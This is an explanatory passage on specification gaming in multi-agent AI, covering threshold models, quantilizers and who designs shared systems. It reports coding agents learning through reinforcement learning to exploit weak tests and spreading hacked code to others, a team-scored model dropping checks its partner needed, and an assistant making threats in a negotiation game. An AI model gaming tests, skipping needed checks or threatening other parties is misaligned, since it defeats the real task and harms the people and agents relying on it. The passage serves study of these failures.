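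Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Manheim quotes, describes specification gaming as "errors in specifying the objective, period". On this view, the agents in the threshold model fail because each optimises its own quantity instead of the shared goal. But giving them the shared goal would not have been enough if each agent still expected the others' behaviour to stay the same. Scoring the whole team isn't a reliable remedy either, because in Malenfant's experiment a team score led one model to stop making checks that its partner might need.

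The spread of hacks among coding agents involved both kinds of fault. The weak tests were a design fault that made hacking possible, and reinforcement learning on those tests taught the source agents to exploit them. Stricter tests would have removed the reward for the three exploits. But correcting a source agent's reward doesn't remove hacked programs that a team has already stored for others to consult, so the team also has to check its shared code.

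Designers can also make an agent optimise less hard. A "quantilizer", for example, picks at random from the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. Manheim thinks such methods can help stop an agent from exploiting others but don't protect it from being exploited.

The objection is weakest when the agents belong to different owners, because then nobody designs the whole system. In the vaccine game, the first team's designer could forbid its assistant from making threats, but with the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the team would score 31 points less. The second team would benefit from the rule but cannot impose it.
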